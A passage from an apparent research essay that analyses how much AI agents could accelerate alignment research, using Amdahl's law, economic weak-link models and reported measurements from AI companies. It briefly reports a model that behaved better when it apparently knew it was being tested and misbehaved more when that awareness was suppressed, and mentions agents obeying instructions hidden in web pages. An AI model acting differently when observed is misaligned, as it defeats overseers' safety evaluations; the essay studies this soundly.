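Amdahl's law assumes that a team works the same way as before, only faster. But when experiments take less time, it makes sense to run more of them and deliberate less. Suppose the team spends two of the four human weeks arguing about which of five test designs is best. If agents try all five instead, their part takes 1.5 weeks rather than 0.3, and the project takes 3.5 weeks rather than 4.3. With ten designs the project would take five weeks, so arguing would be quicker unless the agents could run several designs at once. Skipping the argument also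 works only if the results show which design is best, and they may not if the designs are tests for deception.

The team could also keep to the ten weeks and do a bigger project. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) traces this reply to Amdahl back to a 1988 paper by John Gustafson. If people spend four weeks on their part and agents work for the other six, the agents get through 120 weeks' worth of experiments. In total, the team does 12.4 times as much work as before. It could test many more models and kinds of task, which would show how general the deception is. But if the team has defined deception badly, it will have 20 times as many measurements of the wrong thing.

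Work doesn't stay novel, so *The Novelty Bottleneck* seems too pessimistic in treating the novel part of a task as a limit that more capable AI can't remove by itself. For example, predicting which of two methods would do better on a benchmark took expert judgment until researchers trained a model on several thousand past results. If the human share of the time halved every year, from 40% to 20%, 10% and then 5%, the maximum speed-up would double every year, from 2.5 times to 20 times.

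### Weak links

Economists have studied the same problem in whole economies. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Computers can invert matrices extremely fast, he writes, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines do the vast majority of the weak links. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that Jones reaches this conclusion while accepting that AI will keep improving very rapidly.

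*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds some support for this in American economic history. On individual tasks, machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation has therefore helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. The tasks that stay with people increasingly limit total output.

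How tightly it does so depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Calling it σ, a standard economic formula for the speed-up is

((1 − p) + p × sʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

When σ is 0.5, *r* is −1 and the result is Amdahl's law. Other values give very different answers, even when agents take over 80% of the work in every case:

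| Elasticity of substitution | Agents 20 times faster | Infinitely fast agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (experiments hardly replace judgment) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.8 (experiments replace much of it) | 8.9 | 625 |

The elasticity is probably higher for training a model to refuse jailbreaks, where agents can try 150 methods and keep the best, than for deciding what would count as evidence that a model is honest.

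Weak links don't have to prevent very fast growth. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model by Davidson and colleagues allows growth to accelerate without limit despite weak links if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that growth eventually slows down if either the capabilities of AI agents or the number of agents increases too slowly. More capable agents can do more kinds of task, but running more agents requires more computing power or more efficient use of it.

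Jones's timescale doesn't apply to alignment research, because it describes a whole economy, which includes work like building houses and caring for the sick. A research group has far fewer kinds of task, nearly all of them done on a computer, so AI could automate most of its work long before it automates most of the economy.

### What AI companies have measured

Google DeepMind's safety report on its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though some parts are becoming automated. Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reports that the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and that Argon scored above the trend,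 which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

Under Amdahl's law, AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much overall. If writing code takes 20% of researchers' time, doing it instantly makes research only 1.25 times as fast. The 88% figure doesn't measure how much time people still spend, since steering a change could take a sentence of advice or a day of debugging.

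A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His account sounds more positive than the October report but doesn't necessarily contradict it. AI could be contributing a great deal while each improvement becomes harder to find, leaving the overall pace unchanged. His claim also comes from an interview, which is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

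The highest estimate comes from outside the companies. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, studied Anthropic's records for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

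Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Even if AI caused the whole doubling, humans could still have a large role, because by Amdahl's law agents need only have taken over about half of the original work.

OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research agents were putting in 3.1 working days for every human working day. This measures how much agents work, not how much faster the research goes. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* tracked inputs such as agent use separately from outputs such as experiments and capability scores. The outputs are also getting harder to interpret. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) makes that point about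 METR's own tests of public models.

Public records avoid the problem of confidential evidence. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compared the pace of discovery in several fields. Finding software vulnerabilities and proving mathematical results had clearly sped up. But there was no clear change in two long-running contests, one to train a small language model quickly and the other an image classifier, although AI had contributed to some of the records. In January, other researchers had reported using a simple AI system to beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, so a method can evidently do well on selected problems without speeding up a whole field.

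### Waiting for computers

Part of a research project is neither human work nor work that faster agents can speed up. If a training run takes ten days, it takes ten days whether three agents or 3,000 are waiting for it. Suppose people do 40% of a project, training runs take 20%, and agents do the remaining 40% at 20 times the old speed. The project then goes

1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 ÷ 20) ≈ 1.6

times as fast. If agents also took over everything people did, at the same speed, it would go 4.2 times as fast, and it could never go more than five times as fast.

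More agents help when experiments can run side by side, but not when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Only about 18 ten-day runs fit in six months if they run one after another. The August agents, whose training runs took half an hour, could go through many more rounds in two days. That is a strong reason to use small models, but the April trial on Claude Sonnet 4 showed that a method that works on small models may do nothing for a large one.

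Running more agents also leaves fewer chips for experiments. Lermen's estimate for 10,000 agents assumes that enough computing power remains to test their ideas. If it doesn't, adding agents lengthens the queue of untested ideas.

The supply is growing quickly. Lermen cites estimates that AI computing power doubles every seven months, while better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight. Together they double what developers can effectively do every

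1 ÷ (1/7 + 1/8) ≈ 3.7 months

Extra computing power lets developers run more experiments, but it won't necessarily shorten the longest ones. Developers tend to use it to train bigger models, and alignment researchers then have to repeat their tests on those models.

### Can most alignment work fit into a year?

Some forecasts of rapid AI progress include a critical period of 6 to 12 months in which AI is capable enough to do most of the alignment work. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, disputes the assumption behind these forecasts, which it calls the "big" version of the case for automated alignment research. In this version, alignment research is limited by how capable the AI is, so it will speed up as more capable models make it more urgent. The paper argues that the main limit is structural, and that useful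 automated research depends on building institutional capacity.

If 20 years of alignment research had to fit into one year, as in the forecasts, Amdahl's law implies that people could do at most 5% of the original work, even with infinitely fast agents. For six months, the limit would be 2.5%. Work by institutions is especially hard to speed up. An outside review that takes three months would use half of a six-month period, and a company may also need time to agree on who can stop a release or to give outsiders access to its records. METR's redacted report is a small example, because greater intelligence would not have let the public see the missing evidence.

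A company can ease this problem by hiring reviewers, building its tests and deciding who has the final say before the critical months begin, so that it can spend those months on research. This supports the paper's practical message, but it also means that institutions need not be the main bottleneck.

The best reply to the paper is that some agents had plenty of resources and freedom and still did poor research. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, for example, dropped promising ideas after weak tests and left more than half of their budget unused. A better institution might have rejected their papers sooner, but it would not have made the agents design better experiments. More capable models might design better ones. In the simulator test, the newest models avoided mistakes that weaker models made even after receiving advice.

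Greater capability also brings quick gains where people have set up a good measure of success, as they did for ten alignment failures in the August experiment. But Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also say that people have to rework the benchmarks for each model as the tasks become too easy. So better agents still depend on an institution that keeps producing good tests.

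The paper argues convincingly that smarter models won't be enough, but its case that intelligence isn't a bottleneck is less convincing. Model capability and institutions limit different parts of the work, and removing one limit makes the other matter more.

### Does automation favour capabilities research?

Even a fivefold speed-up could leave alignment research further behind if research on making models more capable went ten times as fast. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* calls which kind of research speeds up more a key question, and Lermen gives three reasons to expect capabilities research to benefit more.

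Capabilities researchers have better scores to aim for than alignment researchers do. When SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, appeared in 2024, the best models solved about 20% of it. By early 2026, several solved more than 85%. Agents can train against scores like these, but qualities such as not seeking power are hard to define, let alone score.

Models may also behave better when they know they are being tested, while they can't pretend to be good at mathematics. In only about 1% of transcripts did Claude Mythos Preview mention that it was being tested, but tools found internal activity suggesting that it knew in 29%. When researchers suppressed that activity, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

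Lermen's third reason is that alignment has unanswered conceptual questions, such as what it means for a system to be aligned and what the system should do when the people instructing it disagree. Capabilities researchers can make progress without answering them.

Jones suggests a further reason, which is that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but speed up the risks. An AI that was superhuman only at programming could do serious damage by hacking the financial system. Similarly, a company can profit from a model that has improved at one thing, but one overlooked failure can invalidate a verdict that a model is safe.

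Computing power may hold back capabilities research more than alignment research, because important capabilities experiments often involve very large models, while much alignment research uses little computing power. Suppose capabilities research is 10% human work, 30% waiting for training runs and 60% work that agents do 20 times faster. Suppose alignment research is 35% human work, 5% waiting and 60% agent work. Both then go about 2.3 times as fast. These shares are invented, but they show that alignment can keep up even if people have to do much more of it. The advantage would shrink if alignment came to need large experiments too. Researchers studying the internals of Claude 3 Sonnet thought that finding all of its features with their methods would take much more computing power than it took to train the model.

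Another objection is that capabilities research isn't easy to automate either. Even with a clear score to aim for, the agents that Owen and Bye tested fell far short of a recent training method developed by humans. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve some alignment problems, since customers don't want agents that obey instructions hidden in a web page. But a company gains less from solving a problem that customers can't see.

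Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that the difficulty of judging research should slow the automation of capabilities work as well as alignment work, giving alignment researchers more time. But he warns that AI might learn to do science in general only late in a period of very rapid progress, when little time would remain for alignment.

The result of this comparison probably depends on the kind of alignment work. Cotton-Barratt sees little need for a special effort to automate alignment experiments, since general AI progress should make that possible anyway. He would rather people specify better what those experiments should measure. To help automate conceptual research, he suggests collecting training data and building benchmarks for it. Someone would need to judge what counts as conceptual progress for those benchmarks.
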